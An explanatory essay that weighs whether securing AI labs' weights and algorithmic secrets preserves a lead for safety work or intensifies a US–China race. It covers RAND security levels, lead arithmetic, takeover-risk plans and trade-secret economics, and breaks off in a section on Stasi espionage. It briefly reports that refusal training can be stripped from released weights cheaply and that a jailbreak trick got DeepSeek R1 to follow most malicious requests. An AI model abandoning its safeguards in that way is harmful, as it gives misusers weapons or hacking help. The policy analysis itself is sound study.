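# Does securing AI labs buy time for careful development or fuel a race?

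## What is secured, from whom, and what a lead is

AI lab security is the protection of a developer's AI models and research against theft and sabotage. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make the most capable systems, and each new system takes a great deal of computing power and skilled labour to build. Rival firms, criminals and foreign intelligence services all have reasons to steal these systems rather than build their own. Many people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI have therefore asked the companies to guard their work much more closely. If nobody can steal from the leading developer, it keeps its lead for longer, but people disagree about what would happen then. The developer could use the extra time to be careful or to go faster, and rivals that can't steal its work may race harder to catch up.

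### Weights and secrets

A trained AI model is physically a file of billions of numbers, called model weights. Training adjusts these weights until the model performs well, and they hold what it has learned. *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, describes a model as "just a large file of numbers on a server".

RAND, the American policy research organisation, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why it focused on this file. The weights are the end product of a lab's spending on data, research, and training runs. The training runs reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that spending and needs only suitable chips and the architecture (the layout of the model before training) to run the stolen model. He may be able to work out the architecture from the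 file itself. One successful copy is enough, and the owner can't take it back. By 2024, RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently.

The same file is also fairly easy to contain. It is terabytes in size, so a lab has a decent chance of noticing or blocking an attempt to copy it out. Most people who work with a model never need to read the weights directly, so the lab can keep them on a few servers and let staff access them only through software that resists copying.

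Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods, recipes and findings that let a developer train better models with the same computing power, such as a new way of cleaning data or an extra training step that makes a finished model much more useful. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms halved the computing power that a language model needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year out of date needs about three times the computing power for the same result.

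These secrets are spread across code, design documents, chat threads, slides for management and the memories of researchers, so nobody can lock them in one server room. Engineers also have to know a method to apply it. Thiergart (2025) noted in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that a secret can be a couple of lines of code. Experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted said the transformer's attention mechanism, which underlies most current language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They worried more about people than about hacking. The RAND team listed 44 routes of attack. The six specific to secrets include former employees, conversations that coax facts out of staff, and people who read a screen over someone's shoulder.

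The two assets are also worth different things to a thief. Stolen weights can be used at once, but they are only one model, which becomes outdated. A stolen method gives the thief nothing to run, but it can improve every model he trains afterward if he has the chips, data and engineers to use it. The RAND team's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had learned the technique before its publication would have gained an advantage in each later generation of models. Some methods stay valuable for weeks and others for years, and a rival may discover the same idea independently. The categories overlap a little, since weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

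Distillation can get around both kinds of protection. A developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which transfers capability without theft of the weights. A lab that sells access to its model can limit distillation, but can't prevent it entirely unless it stops selling access.

### Five levels, five attackers

RAND also supplied the five-level security scale, SL1 to SL5, that people in this debate normally use. Each level corresponds to an attacker that the lab should be able to stop. The resources in the last column are upper limits for a single operation.

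| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers and untargeted attacks | One person with some expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic or moderate effort | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist groups, and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee who already has access |
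| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion |

Insiders appear only at SL3. A lab at SL2 may keep out most hackers and still lose everything to one disgruntled researcher.

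The top two rows of attackers are largely the same states, but they differ in how badly the state wants the file. The leading cyber powers can mount more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year, but only a handful of SL5-type ones. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024), a former member of Anthropic's security team, said that SL4 might be enough for a company that is number 400 on China's list of targets, but he expected the top AI companies to be much higher on the list. So the security level a lab needs depends on what others think its models are worth, and it will rise as the models improve.

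RAND also uses weaker wording for its top level, SL5. It says a system at any of the four lower levels "can likely" thwart its attackers, but for an SL5 system it says only that someone could plausibly make that claim. A first version of a detailed standard for SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026. Outside estimates have put most leading labs nearer the middle of the scale than the top.

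Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same five attackers for secrets, but with a separate list of defences. A lab could reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its secrets. The upper levels are much harder on staff when a lab is protecting knowledge rather than weights. Level 5 for secrets means no remote work, restrictions on travel, and living quarters on site.

### A lead, and how to spend it

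The leader is the developer or country with the most capable AI, and the follower is the one closest behind. The lead is the time the follower would need to match what the leader has now. The distinction between companies and countries matters because a company can have a small lead over a domestic competitor while its country has a large lead over a foreign rival.

Suppose the follower is nine months behind the leader and both would otherwise advance at the same pace. The leader stops all work on new capabilities for six months and moves its researchers and chips to safety, testing its current model and looking for ways to keep the next one under control. The follower carries on, so when the leader resumes, it has spent six months of its lead and has three left. Spending a lead means slowing or stopping while still ahead, and using the time and computing power for safety. Going at half speed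 for a year would also use up six months of the lead, since the follower would cover twelve months of ground while the leader covered six. A full stop of ten months would put the leader one month behind.

Racing means taking less care in order to reach a capability before a rival does. A developer races when it skips tests, or moves chips from safety work to the next training run, because it fears coming second. Working fast is not racing by itself. A developer with a lead can still race. The leader in the example could keep its nine-month lead, use none of that time for safety work, and try to extend the lead to twelve months.

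If the follower steals the weights on the first day of the pause, the lead on that model shrinks from nine months to the time it takes to get the model running, perhaps weeks. The leader can then no longer stop for six months and remain ahead. Stealing a method that saves the follower three months can have the same effect, because it leaves a lead of six months, all of which the planned pause would use up. These figures slightly overstate what the follower gains from stealing the weights, because a follower with a fifth of the leader's chips can run only about a fifth as many copies of the same model.

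### When the stolen model can do research

The example assumes a steady pace, which AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do AI research, would upset. As long as people do the research, a thief who takes the weights gets a product, but his own scientists still have to invent its successor. If the model can do much of their work, he can also use it to help develop that successor.

How much a stolen model would speed up the follower depends on how many chips he has. AI Lab Watch, a blog on the safety practices of AI companies, made a rough guess that AI systems as useful to a company as making its employees ten times faster would speed up overall progress only about threefold, because progress depends more on computing power than on labour. In the example, a follower who stole such a model and had enough chips to use it fully would then cover in three months the ground that used to take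 nine. The leader would be moving faster too, so a three-month lead would contain as much progress as nine months did before, and he would have more to lose from a single theft.

Sabotage becomes more tempting for the same reason. Thiergart argued that a developer whose systems went down just as automated research took off might never catch up, though she said she did not know whether that would take a delay of days or months.

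### Three effects of security

Arguments about lab security often run together three effects that can come apart.

One reason to secure a model's weights is to prevent misuse by thieves. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove that training. Ladish reported that his research group had done this to Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released, for a few hundred dollars. With a far more capable model, the same method could give anyone who had the weights help with weapons or hacking.

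Security also preserves a lead, in this case the nine months, because the follower has to do the work itself. The leader may or may not use that time well.

The remaining effect is on incentives, and it depends on how secure people believe the models are, which may differ from how secure they actually are. A government that thinks it can steal the leader's model later has less reason to fund a crash programme now, and investors may put less into a model that others will soon have for nothing. If they all became convinced that theft was impossible, their plans might change long before anyone tried to break in.

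A given level of protection can provide one of these without the others. At SL3, a lab can keep a dangerous model away from criminal gangs, and probably its methods away from a rival company's hired spies if it guards those to the same standard. Protecting a lead over a foreign state that has made the lab a priority takes SL5 or something close to it, so the dispute about racing between countries is mostly about the top of RAND's scale. The disagreement is over the lead and the incentives, not misuse. Jordan, one of the doubters, left misuse out of his argument in *Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse* and granted that anyone who worries mainly about misuse has a much stronger case for more security.

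### How the dispute arose

The early case for securing AI labs met little opposition. In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022), Ladish and Heim urged people concerned about AI risk to take up security work. They worried that states might steal artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a human's. They wrote that keeping those states out would ease the competitive pressure on developers and make it harder for incautious actors to build AGI. They mentioned costs, such as investment, staff training and background checks, but described the effect on the race only as a benefit. Hardly anyone was doing this work at the time. Ladish later recalled that he and one colleague, both part-time, had been Anthropic's entire security team.

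The doubts came in short posts and comment threads on the same community's forums. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a two-paragraph post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that protected weights make winning more valuable to a state and losing worse for its rivals, so both have more reason to race. The post calls this effect plausible but does not call security harmful on balance. Jordan went further, describing support for stronger security as a "consensus view" and saying it was not at all clear to him that the consensus was right. Others worried that a country unable to see inside a rival's lab would assume the worst and speed up.

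## The case that security buys time for careful development

The usual argument for securing AI labs is that it gives the leading developer time to be careful. This argument has five premises:

1. A rival that stole the leader's model or methods would close most of the gap.
2. Better security would prevent the theft, or delay it for long enough to matter.
3. The leader cares about safety, and is more careful than the rival.
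4. The leader will spend the extra time on safety work, and the work will reduce the danger.
5. The rival won't speed up by enough to cancel the gain.

The consequences depend on which premise is wrong. If thieves get in anyway, or gain little from what they take, the leader has mostly wasted its money. If the leader is reckless, or the rival responds by racing harder, security could make things worse. Supporters usually argue for two or three of the premises and assume the rest.

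### What a thief would gain

Leopold Aschenbrenner's worst fear in *Lock Down the Labs* (June 2024) is that China steals a model able to do AI research just before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly build better versions of themselves. China could then automate its own research even if it had been far behind. America would lose its lead and have to rush through the most dangerous stage of development. He thinks a lead of one or two years leaves a reasonable margin for safety, while one or two months leaves none.

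Aschenbrenner gives a historical example of keeping a method secret. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite was suitable for a nuclear reactor, and his colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. A few months later, Walther Bothe in Germany made a faulty measurement and concluded that graphite would not work. The Germans had no published result to check his against, so they turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner believes doomed their project. Keeping Fermi's result secret may have delayed the Germans by years, but only because Bothe had made a mistake. It would hardly have delayed a rival who had measured correctly.

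Aschenbrenner also predicted that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and at least two accounts suggest that Chinese labs have kept up by other means. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation of American models. Rohit Krishnan, in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, said that espionage and stolen weights did not seem to be driving Chinese progress. Neither account rules out an undetected theft, but both suggest that a follower can stay fairly close without stealing the weights. If so, protecting the weights will not create a long lead by itself.

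Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thinks thieves would have a harder time than Aschenbrenner expects. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, he argued that a thief with a perfect copy of a model might still need time to rebuild much of the software around it and learn how its developers use it.

### Whether security would stop him

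Aschenbrenner is pessimistic about what companies can do alone. He reported one security expert's estimate that even after a private crash security programme, China could probably steal an AGI's weights if it made this its top priority. The expert thought that getting the chance of theft below 10% would more or less require a government project.

Karnofsky thinks security can buy time without making theft impossible. In his view, imperfect measures could make each attempt at theft take months or more, and a delay of months may be all that a careful leader needs. Good detection would help too, because a government that knows who stole a model can retaliate.

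Whatever the target, a lab has to start work on security early. In *Why Security Comes First*, written shortly before the second Trump administration took office, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage gave this as a reason to put security ahead of safety research. He expects AI systems to do much of the safety research later on, with each model helping to make the next one safer. But they can't do the same for secure chips, new data centres and security clearances, which take longer than the gap between model generations. According to Aschenbrenner, a lab that starts too late will reach the brink of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and have to either press on and expect a theft, or wait for the security work and perhaps lose its lead anyway.

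Companies have little incentive to invest in security early. Brundage pointed out that a company may never discover a theft, and that the public may never hear about it if the company does. The company pays for the protection, while most of the harm from a theft falls on other people. A company that acts alone also gives its competitors an advantage, so he wants companies to act together.

Security also slows the leader down. Aschenbrenner thinks the country should accept a 10% slowdown, because 90% of the progress kept secret is worth more than all of it shared with China. Over a year, a 10% slowdown shortens the lead by 1.2 months. Security at that level therefore protects the lead only if it prevents thefts that would have saved the follower more than 1.2 months a year. Stealing a model that can do research would easily save the follower that much time, but stealing one that will be out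 of date by the autumn might not.

### Seventeen months instead of five

A forum commenter who writes as tlevin gives a numerical example of the argument. Developer X has an AI agent that can do about 90% of the work of AI research. X has enough chips to train a much better agent in four months, and that agent could train something close to a superintelligence in another four. Its rival Y has a fifth of X's computing power, so each of these steps would take Y 20 months. If Y steals X's current agent, it can start training the better one immediately. Otherwise, Y must first build an agent as good as X's current one, which would take about 18 months (probably between 12 and 24).

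If everything goes as expected, X reaches superintelligence in 8 months and wins easily, since Y needs 40 months with the stolen agent and 58 without it. But X is frightened because it can't be sure of these figures. It thinks each of its own steps could take 2 to 8 months, and each of Y's could take 5 to 80. After a theft, tlevin reasoned, X could count on only 5 months before Y had superintelligence, which is less than the 8 it expects to need. Neither side could check the other's promise to slow down, so both would hurry. If the weights were safe, X could add the 12 months that Y would need at a minimum to catch up, for a total of 17. X could then give more than half of its computing power to safety and still expect to finish in time. It would also have 17 months instead of 5 to negotiate with Y.

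This calculation is wrong because the five months cover only one of the two steps Y must take. If both steps take the shortest time in the range, Y needs 10 months after a theft and 22 months without one.

| | One step counted | Both steps counted |
|---|---|---|
| Time X can count on if Y steals the weights | 5 months | 10 months |
| Time X can count on if Y can't steal them | 17 months | 22 months |
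| Gain from security | 12 months | 12 months |
| Time X expects to need at full speed | 8 months | 8 months |
| Computing power X can spare for safety after a theft | None | 20% |
| Computing power X can spare for safety without a theft | 53% | 64% |

Security still gains X 12 months, because Y loses that time before it takes either step. But after a theft, X would now have two months to spare, instead of being three months short as in the original figures. Even Y's ten months are pessimistic, since Y would have to be lucky twice in a row. Security matters more if X's own work goes badly. If each step took X eight months, it would need 16 months in total. It would be six months short after a theft, but have six months to spare without one.

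X's fear also depends on Y being fast while X is slow. If the steps are harder than expected, they will probably be harder for both, and Y will still take about five times as long. So X's lead in this example depends more on having more chips than on secrecy. If Y had as many chips as X, a theft would put both eight months from superintelligence and leave X no time to spare, so security is worth most against a rival that has the chips to use what it steals.

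The gain can't be larger than X's initial lead. The example gives X a lead of about 18 months, which is generous by recent standards. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that America led China by "at least several months". If Y needed only four months to match X's agent, perfect security would give X four extra months, or 14 in all, and X could spare 43% of its computing power instead of 64%.

### What the extra months are for

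Supporters want the time mainly for alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. They fear that a misaligned system more capable than people could take control. They want most of the time late in development, because much alignment research is easier with powerful AI systems to experiment on, and those systems could do some of the research themselves. Karnofsky thinks a lead of several months at that stage could allow a huge amount of automated alignment research. If that research failed, the leading developer could use the same systems to build convincing demonstrations of the danger, which might persuade other developers to stop.

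Aschenbrenner would use a lead for similar purposes. He wants room for an extra six months of alignment research during an intelligence explosion. If AI systems invented new weapons, he would use some of the lead to have the same systems develop defences. He also wants political leaders to have time to think, since events would move faster than they are used to.

Opinions differ on how much safer this would make anyone. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, who researches the risk of AI takeover, describes five plans, A through E, sorted by how much political will there is and how much time that provides.

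- Plan A needs strong international cooperation. Development slows down under control, which leaves ten years for safety work.
- Plan B needs the US government, which secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for a concentrated safety effort.
- Plan C needs only a leading company that is willing to spend its own lead of two to nine months. It then hands the work over to AI systems quickly, and perhaps untidily.
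- Plan D is for a company whose leaders mostly don't care. A small team inside it gets a little computing power and tries to make the handover to AI systems plausibly safe.
- Plan E is hardly a plan. Almost nobody is working on the problem, so the main task is to create the political will for something better.

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Both figures are one researcher's judgement. The difference between them reflects more than ten extra years, because people in Plan A also care much more about the problem than those in Plan E and would presumably use any given month better.

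Security matters most for Plans B and C, because both depend on a lead. If a rival steals the model, the leaders of a Plan C company will have about as much time as the small team in Plan D, however much they care about safety. Under Plan A the time comes from an agreement, so nobody needs a large lead. Greenblatt thought most effort should go into Plans C and D, so he was preparing mainly for a lead of a few months or none.

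His Plan A is different from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his team, though both gain time through a deal. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China in that scenario agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and check each other's compliance. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after about a decade of work on alignment.

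A lead also helps if the leader wants to stop altogether. Brundage argued that nobody can govern a technology that keeps spreading. If several groups have copies of a dangerous model, the leader can pause its own work but not theirs, and regulators may not even know whom to talk to.

### Whether safety needs a lead at all

Safety may cost so little that a developer needs little or no lead to pay for it. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimated the cost of American safety laws, looking at bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These bills require the largest companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models can help with things like biological weapons, and tell the government if the models can.

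He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do tests of this kind, have budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work. Training OpenAI's GPT-6 would likely cost $25 billion or more, so the tests would add about 0.1%. People at AI labs told him that delay, extra staff and complexity would bring the increase to around 1%. He guessed that the next round of demands, for outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1%. America had about ten times China's computing power, and the combined 2% would reduce its effective lead to about 9.8 times.

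Alexander also estimated that a tenfold advantage in computing power was worth one to two years. At that rate, a 2% rise in costs sets America back by three to six days, a delay it could accept without having to protect a year-long lead.

Krishnan agreed with most of the essay but thought this was the wrong way to measure the cost. Rules slow down a whole organisation, including the people who never touch the tests. He gave the example of Facebook's legal department, which has roughly 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees but, in his view, strains the business by far more than 2.5%. Speed would matter most if AI systems start to improve themselves, because more progress would then happen each month. Alexander replied that he had already multiplied the direct cost by ten to cover this kind of friction, and that raising it again would be double counting. Krishnan answered that friction limits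 how fast an organisation can move at all, so treating it as a small added expense misses most of its effect.

He gave no figure of his own, so the size of their disagreement is unclear. If the true figure were ten times Alexander's 2%, the setback would be one to two months. America could absorb that if its lead were a year, but not easily if it were three months.

They were arguing about tests and paperwork, which slow a lab much less than the safety work in the previous section. By Alexander's exchange rate, a leader that moves half of its computing power to alignment loses between three and a half and seven months. That is comparable to a six-month halt, though a limit on the size of training runs could cause a longer delay, depending on how long it lasted. So Alexander could be right that ordinary safety rules don't need a protected lead, even if Greenblatt's Plan C is impossible without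 one. Alexander wants America to guard its secrets anyway, and he considers SB 53's requirement that companies report how they secure their unreleased weights a point in the bill's favour.

### Whether the leader would use the time well

The argument depends on the leading lab wanting to be careful, which is hard to know in advance. Karnofsky saw no foolproof way to judge whether the people who run a lab deserve trust. Until AI systems become dangerous enough to threaten everyone, he wrote, a lab can always say it must move fast and raise money today so that it can do good later. He still thought outsiders could, to some extent, tell better labs from worse ones. He disclosed that his wife is president of Anthropic and owns significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

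Aschenbrenner's plan has the same difficulty. He wants America to compete hard for a lead and then, if necessary, "cash in" part of it for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites that passage as an example of turning the risk of misalignment into an argument for racing. Under his plan, America would certainly race, but it would develop AI carefully only if someone later decided that the time had come.

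Anthropic says that close competition makes caution harder, because companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also says that Chinese labs are less careful than American ones. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tried a common trick for getting around safeguards on a version of DeepSeek's R1, the model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

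Anthropic competes with these labs and would gain from the policies it recommends, but the test results come from the government. Those results concern only misuse, though, and a company that trains its model to refuse criminals may still be unwilling to give up six months of its lead.

In the 2028 scenario Anthropic hopes for, nobody slows down to use the lead either. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the gap is still growing. The lead gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules and a stronger position in talks with China. This claim is weaker than Karnofsky's or Greenblatt's because it requires only that companies and governments behave better when nobody is close behind them, not that anyone stops.

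The commenter tlevin was more worried about what X would do in secret. If the world learned almost immediately that X was close to superintelligence, X would face enormous pressure to share power and make binding promises. If nobody outside knew, X might use its 17 months to seize power. Security measures that hide a lab's progress from thieves can also hide it from everyone else, so this version of the argument needs disclosure rules as well as security. tlevin also conceded that more projects might be better than fewer if misalignment is unlikely and the greater danger is a small group using AI to take over a country.

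### Whether the rival would speed up

All of these calculations assume that Y's effort stays constant, but Y may respond to losing access by working harder. Y expects to reach superintelligence in 40 months with the stolen agent and in 58 months without it. If Y went 45% faster from the start, it would cancel the whole benefit of X's security. Speed depends on computing power in this example, so Y would need 45% more chips.

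Whether China could do that depends on export controls, the American rules that restrict sales of advanced chips. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, so China could not easily get the extra chips from its own largest supplier. But Anthropic also reports that Chinese companies smuggle in American chips and train models in data centres in Southeast Asia, where the current rules don't reach them. Anthropic's plan for a lead of 12 to 24 months relies on closing these gaps and stopping distillation much more than on protecting weights from theft. Someone who wants security to buy time therefore has a reason to want tight export controls too, since they limit how far a rival can speed up.

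Aschenbrenner instead expects China to make an all-out effort once it understands what AGI would mean, spending billions of dollars on espionage and building data centres that may be larger than America's. If he is right, American security can't provoke much extra effort, because China will already be doing as much as it can. It would also mean that X can't rely on Y having a fifth of its chips.

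*The Hopium Wars* argues against Western countries banding together to win the AI race. It rejects the assumption that China's effort is independent of America's, arguing that a Western drive for a decisive lead virtually guarantees a Chinese one and that both sides will then cut corners on safety. On that view, a lab could keep every file secret and still end up with less time for careful development.

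## The case that a protected lead makes racing more attractive

The Effective Altruism Forum post on weight security and racing argues that better security could give a rival a reason to speed up. A country that expects to steal the leader's finished model can accept coming second, but not if security prevents the theft. The leader also gains more by coming first, because it keeps the model to itself.

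Jordan reached a similar view by imagining two extreme worlds. In the first, anyone can steal any trained model. Training a model then brings no profit or military advantage, so hardly anyone pays for it. AGI would arrive only if some rich group thought everyone should have it and funded it as philanthropy. In the second, theft is impossible, and the first company or country to build AGI could dominate the others, so everyone has a huge incentive to invest and race.

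Jordan thought the real world was somewhere between the two extremes. He thought that states could almost certainly steal from the three biggest labs, that organised criminals and rival companies perhaps could, and that most private individuals could not. Each improvement in security leaves fewer possible thieves and moves the world closer to the second extreme.

### What winning is worth

Suppose two countries are racing to build AGI. V_win is what a country gets if it alone has AGI, V_lose is what it gets if only its rival does, and V_shared is what it gets if both do. Let q be the chance that the loser steals the winner's model soon enough to matter. The winner can expect (1 − q)V_win + qV_shared, and the loser can expect (1 − q)V_lose + qV_shared. Subtracting one from the other gives:

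Gain from winning = (1 − q)(V_win − V_lose)

V_shared cancels out because a theft leaves both countries in the same position, whichever of them built the model. The table uses made-up values of 100 for V_win, 40 for V_shared and 0 for V_lose.

| Chance of theft (q) | Winner expects | Loser expects | Gain from winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 80% | 52 | 32 | 20 |
| 20% | 88 | 8 | 80 |
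| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The top and bottom rows show Jordan's two worlds. If security cuts the chance of theft from 80% to 20%, the gain from winning rises from 20 to 80. More than half of that increase comes from the winner keeping its prize, and the rest from the loser missing out.

The fourfold rise occurs only if the thief ends up level with the winner. A country with fewer chips would gain less from the same stolen file. Suppose that after a theft the original winner still gets 60 and the thief only 20. Winning is then worth 52 when the chance of theft is 80% and 88 when it is 20%, a rise of about 70% instead of 300%.

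How much security adds to the value of winning also depends on how quickly a lead becomes permanent. If a country could use AGI to gain a permanent advantage within a few weeks, a theft two months later would come too late. Even a badly protected lab would then face little risk of a theft that matters, and better security would add little to a prize that was already enormous.

### When only one country is secure

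So far both countries have had the same security. Now suppose America protects its labs and China does not. If America wins, China has a 20% chance of stealing America's model. If China wins, America still has an 80% chance of stealing China's.

America now expects 88 if it wins and 32 if it loses, so winning is worth 56 to it. China expects 52 if it wins and 8 if it loses, so winning is worth 44.

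| Who is secure | America's gain from winning | China's gain from winning |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 20 |
| America only | 56 | 44 |
| Both | 80 | 80 |

China's incentive to race more than doubles, even though its own labs are as easy to steal from as before. It has lost its fallback, so coming second would be worse for it.

How much each country's incentive rises depends on the value of sharing AGI. America's gain from winning rises by the fall in q times (V_win − V_shared), and China's rises by the fall in q times (V_shared − V_lose). If V_shared were 80 instead of 40, America's gain would rise by only 12 and China's by 48. So if both countries think sharing AGI is almost as good as having it alone, securing American labs adds little to America's incentive and a lot to China's. China's incentive would fall only if China preferred America having AGI alone to sharing it, in which case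 China would have no reason to steal the model.

### From a bigger prize to less caution

A country that values winning more won't necessarily take more risks, so the argument has to link the two. Suppose America could raise its chance of winning by ten percentage points by skipping some safety tests, with an expected harm of 5 from accidents. If winning is worth 20 in the same units, the extra ten points are worth 2, so America runs the tests. If winning is worth 80, they are worth 8, so America skips them. In some formal race models, a higher prize also leads to less safety.

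But ten points is a large gain, and it assumes a close race. A leader that was far ahead might gain only one point by skipping the tests, which would be worth 0.8 even with the larger prize, so it would still run them. Security also prevents some thefts during the race, before anyone has AGI, that would keep the follower close behind. It can therefore raise the prize while lowering the number of points a leader gains by hurrying. In this example, the two effects cancel if the benefit of skipping the tests falls from 10 points to 2.5. People who expect security to buy time are mostly thinking of thefts during the race, while those who expect it to cause racing are mostly thinking of a theft at the end.

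Jordan mentioned another way poor security might encourage caution. A company whose models were obviously easy to steal might realise that someone would misuse their dangerous capabilities, and decide not to create them. A company that trusted its security would have one less reason to hold back.

### Why anyone invests in a model that states can steal

Jordan saw a problem with his own argument. If several governments could immediately steal an AGI, and the thefts would wipe out most of the return, then nobody should be paying much to build one. Yet OpenAI had raised $40 billion in its latest funding round, with the explicit goal of building AGI. He couldn't explain this, and he was just as puzzled that people invest in open-source models, which anyone can copy.

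One possible explanation is that investors want commercial returns, which don't require sole possession of a model. A foreign intelligence service that stole a copy couldn't easily take away the customers who pay the company for access. It would need many chips, a sales operation, and buyers willing to rely on a stolen product. By the time it had all of these, the company might be selling something better. Meta was willing to pay to train Llama 2, though it later gave up sole possession by releasing the weights.

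If this explanation is right, security affects companies much less than the table implies. Suppose AGI would bring a company commercial returns worth 400 on the same scale, whether or not a foreign state stole a copy. Cutting the chance of theft from 80% to 20% would then raise the company's total expected gain from AGI from 420 to 480, or 14%. For a government that cared only about its position against a rival, the gain would still quadruple. On these figures, stronger security would barely change the plans of OpenAI's investors but could change those of a defence ministry.

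Companies need protection from competitors who could sell the same model to their customers. The forum writer habryka makes a related point about moats, the barriers that keep competitors out. But SL3 should already keep out industrial spies. The last and most expensive improvements mainly protect a lab from foreign states, so they should matter least to ordinary investors.

Investors may also expect the labs to become much more secure before AGI arrives, in which case providing that security would not bring in much new money. Or perhaps they have hardly thought about theft. Any of these explanations would make Jordan's effect on private investment small, but they are little help in predicting what governments would do.

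### Trade-secret laws and research budgets

Economists have studied what companies do when the law makes their secrets safer. American trade-secret law used to come from court decisions, which varied from state to state, and some states had few or none. In 1979 a national conference of law commissioners recommended a common statute, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, and 44 states had enacted it by 2010. The act made merely acquiring someone's secret misappropriation and protected secrets that were not in continuous business use.

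In *Law and Innovation*, Png (2017) examined how the Uniform Trade Secrets Act affected research and development (R&D) at American businesses between 1979 and 1998. He scored each state's legal protection of trade secrets from 0 to 1. His companion paper, *Secrecy and Patents*, shows that the act changed some states' scores far more than others. California rose from 0.22 to 0.47 in 1985 and Illinois from 0 to 0.70 in 1988, while Arkansas fell from 0.50 to 0.40. States also adopted the act in different years, which makes it easier to separate its effect from national trends.

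Larger companies and those in high-tech industries did more R&D under the act. Png found that the average company's R&D rose by 3.2% in pharmaceuticals and 3.1% in computers and office equipment, but did not change significantly in soaps and cleaners or in industrial machinery.

We would expect this increase from the prize argument for companies whose own secrets become safer, but it is small. In the earlier example of developer X and its rival Y, security delays Y by 18 months, and Y would have to go 45% faster to make up the whole delay. If Y went only 3.2% faster, it would make up less than two months.

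An AI race between states could easily produce a bigger reaction. The act made theft riskier but still possible, and competitors could still discover a secret independently or by taking a product apart. None of these companies could have used a better drug or office machine to dominate a rival country. Png also measured how companies responded to protection of their own secrets, whereas Y has lost access to someone else's.

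However, Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018) concluded in *Trade Secrets and Innovation* that stronger trade secret protection of one kind harms innovation. They studied a doctrine that lets an employer stop an inventor from moving to a competitor if he would "inevitably disclose" its secrets, and compared the patents of inventors in states that adopted it with those of inventors elsewhere.

Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation here, because a company that can rely on secrecy has less need of them. In *Secrecy and Patents*, Png found that companies took out 38.6% fewer patents one year after the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, with smaller effects later, although his other paper had found more R&D. He also noted that some studies of the inevitable-disclosure doctrine had found more patenting and others less, depending on the sample and on how they represented the law.

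A patent also tells competitors how an invention works. Ganglmair and Reimers (2024), in *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, found that stronger trade-secret protection disproportionately reduced patents on processes. In their simulations, such changes in disclosure could have large effects on inventions that build on earlier ones. A recipe for training a model is a process that outsiders can't see by using the finished product. So a lab that guards its methods might spend slightly more on research while everyone else makes slower progress, which would lengthen its lead.

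### A follower that could steal

East Germany was in a position like Y's for most of the Cold War. It was far behind a richer rival, a Western trade embargo cut it off from advanced technology, and its secret police, the Stasi, were very good at stealing. Nearly 3,000 informants supplied the Stasi with scientific and technical material. East German companies could request specific items from the Stasi. In November 1986 Carl Zeiss Jena, an optics company, asked for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and informants delivered relevant material between May and September 1988.

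The Stasi's database of this material survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used it to estimate how the spying affected East German productivity, meaning how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They matched 151,627 pieces of information to 16 industries and compared the amount each industry received with later changes in its productivity gap with West Germany.

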